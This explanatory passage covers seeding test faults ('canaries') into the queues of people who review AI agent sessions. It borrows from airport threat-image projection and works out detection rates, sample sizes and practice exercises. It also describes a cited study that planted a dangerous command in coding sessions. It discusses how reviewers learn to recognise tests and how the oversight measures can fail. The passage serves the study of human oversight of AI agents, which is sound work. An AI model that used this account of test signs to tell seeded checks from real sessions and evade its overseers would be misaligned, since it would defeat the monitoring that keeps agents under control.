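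Seeded test items give screeners feedback that real luggage almost never provides, and they measure the share of threats a screener detects. At many airports, EU rules bar screeners whose hit rate is too low from screening until they have retrained and passed a test. The idea of seeding test items predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to proposals for radar operators and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

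Seeding may also help when targets are rare. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, links rare targets to the loss of attention that Bainbridge described. If one bag in a million contains a bomb, a screener may never see one in a career. With a projected threat in one bag out of 50, the same screener finds several in a shift and has a reason to keep looking.

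Rising scores on projected threats don't prove that people are getting better at finding real ones, because they may be learning to recognise the projections. A projected knife can look slightly wrong, for example by not lining up with the objects around it. In one set of airport images, about one projected image in six had such flaws, but they affected detection only a little compared with other factors.

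Faking a convincing transcript is probably harder than adding a knife to an X-ray image. Reviewers might notice an invented customer name, a familiar template or a session with no follow-up messages. Suppose a reviewer detects half of all faults but recognises 30 percent of the seeded ones as tests. The measured detection rate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 percent, and it rises as the reviewer learns more signs of a test. A company could limit this by changing one step in real sessions and using each test item only once. It would also have to make sure that a test item never runs if a reviewer approves it.

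If the spacecraft simulation results also apply to review queues, the choice of which faults to plant matters as much as how they are disguised. Reviewers who see only edited tests as planted faults may learn to look only for edited tests.

### How many test items a reviewer needs

Suppose a company wants to know each month whether a reviewer detects 50 or 70 percent of faults. If it uses ten seeded items and a pass mark of seven, a reviewer who detects 50 percent would pass 17 percent of the time by luck, and one who detects 70 percent would fail 35 percent of the time.

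| Seeded items a month | Pass mark | 50% reviewer passes by luck | 70% reviewer fails by bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 35% |
| 40 | 26 | 4% | 19% |

About 40 items a month are enough to judge a reviewer's score reasonably well. At 6 minutes each, they take the reviewer 4 hours. Checking whether training has raised the score from 50 to 70 percent takes more items, because the score before training is uncertain too. The company would need about 93 items before training and 93 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive.

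If a team of ten shares the items, each reviewer needs only about four for a monthly check on the team's average. To evaluate a training course, each reviewer needs nine or ten items before the course and as many after it. Neither number is enough to appraise an individual, but managers may be tempted to use the scores for that.

The calculation assumes that the items are equally hard, but the defects in the coding experiment varied in difficulty. If one month's items were easy, reviewers could seem to have improved greatly. Drawing the items at random from one large pool would help. The company also has to count how often reviewers flag sound sessions, because a reviewer who flags everything will find every seeded fault.

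With 40 seeded faults a month, a reviewer who finds a serious fault could also reasonably assume that it is another test and report it without urgency. Someone who handles 600 sessions a month with a fault rate of 0.5 percent sees about 3 real faults, so 93 percent of the faults in their queue would be tests.

### Practice with answers

Seeded items show people that they missed something, but being told once gives them little chance to improve. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term "deliberate practice" for training designed to improve a skill. The learner works on a particular weakness through tasks just beyond their current ability, gets prompt feedback and tries again. A violinist does this by repeating one hard passage with a teacher, but mostly not by playing familiar pieces at weddings every weekend.

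A reviewer's queue resembles the weddings in that cases arrive in whatever order the agents finish them, and the reviewer seldom gets a second try at the same kind of fault. Experience also teaches the reviewer mostly that flags are usually false. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, the reviewer can learn up to 495 times that a flag was false, while the 30 real faults they dismiss may never come up again.

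Airport screeners get something closer to deliberate practice from X-Ray Tutor, training software that adjusts its difficulty to each person's progress. Schwaninger and Wales report that screeners' performance had improved after a year of computer-based training. X-ray images suit this method because a trainer can produce thousands of them and knows the right answer to each.

A similar exercise for AI reviewers could use altered copies of old sessions. The reviewer would choose a check, run it and say what the result meant. The software would then immediately show the fault and a check that would have exposed it. Next, it would offer a new case with the same weakness in a different form. For example, a reviewer who tested only charges in the refund task would next get a booking program that fails only when one class starts as another ends. The exercise is meant to teach reviewers to look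 for inputs on which right and wrong code give different answers.

Practice away from the queue also lets people try a better method while it still slows them down. Participants in the coding experiment found more silent defects after one round of results. This is a hopeful sign, but the experiment had no comparison group.

### Proposals for people who supervise agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi combine many of these ideas into a programme for companies that build or use AI agents. They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. Besides interface changes, they propose seeded errors (which they call canaries), rotation between tasks, enforced breaks, regular work without AI, and training in evaluating output and monitoring one's own attention. A missed canary could trigger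 a break, a change of task or retraining.

The paper draws on earlier research and does not test the programme. The evidence for its parts comes from quite different groups of people.

| Proposal | Closest test described here | Tried on people supervising AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Anthropic swapped a dangerous command into coding sessions | Yes, to measure attention but not to improve it |
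| Training in which errors to expect | Manzey's group let students see an aid fail | No, students ran a simulated life-support system |
| Rotation and breaks | Studies of attention over time, including one of airport screeners | No, and they measured the decline, not the remedy |
| Regular work without AI | Manzey's group had students return to manual control | No, and it measured skill, not the effect of exercises |
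| Training in self-monitoring | None | No trial reported by Mitchell and colleagues |

Evidence on attention gives some support to rotation. CASRA cites a study of airport screeners in which performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, though it considered the pattern over a full hour unclear. But a reviewer halfway through a long transcript can't hand it over without losing track of what the agent did earlier, so rotation suits short permission requests better. Rotation also wouldn't have helped the many testers in Anthropic's study who approved the dangerous command before they had much time to tire.

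Practice without AI is more promising for some skills than for others. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students worked with an aid for several sessions and then had to manage faults manually again. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs did not improve at stabilising the system as the other students did. All groups got better at diagnosing faults, including those with a diagnostic aid. A company should therefore find out which skills its tools displace before it spends hours on unaided practice. For a reviewer who uses an automatic monitor, one such skill may be choosing which part of an unflagged session to read.

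Training in self-monitoring is supposed to teach people to notice when their attention is slipping. This may be hard, since the students who used Gemini didn't notice the extra effort and the programmers in the coding experiment couldn't judge whether their usual checking was enough. Reviewers would probably need an outside measure to compare with their own impressions. For example, a trainer could ask them to estimate their detection rate at the end of each week, then show them how many of the seeded faults they found.

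Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse them in performance reviews. That reuse could also undermine the training, because a reviewer who loses pay for every missed item has good reason to learn what the test items look like and to warn colleagues when a new one appears.
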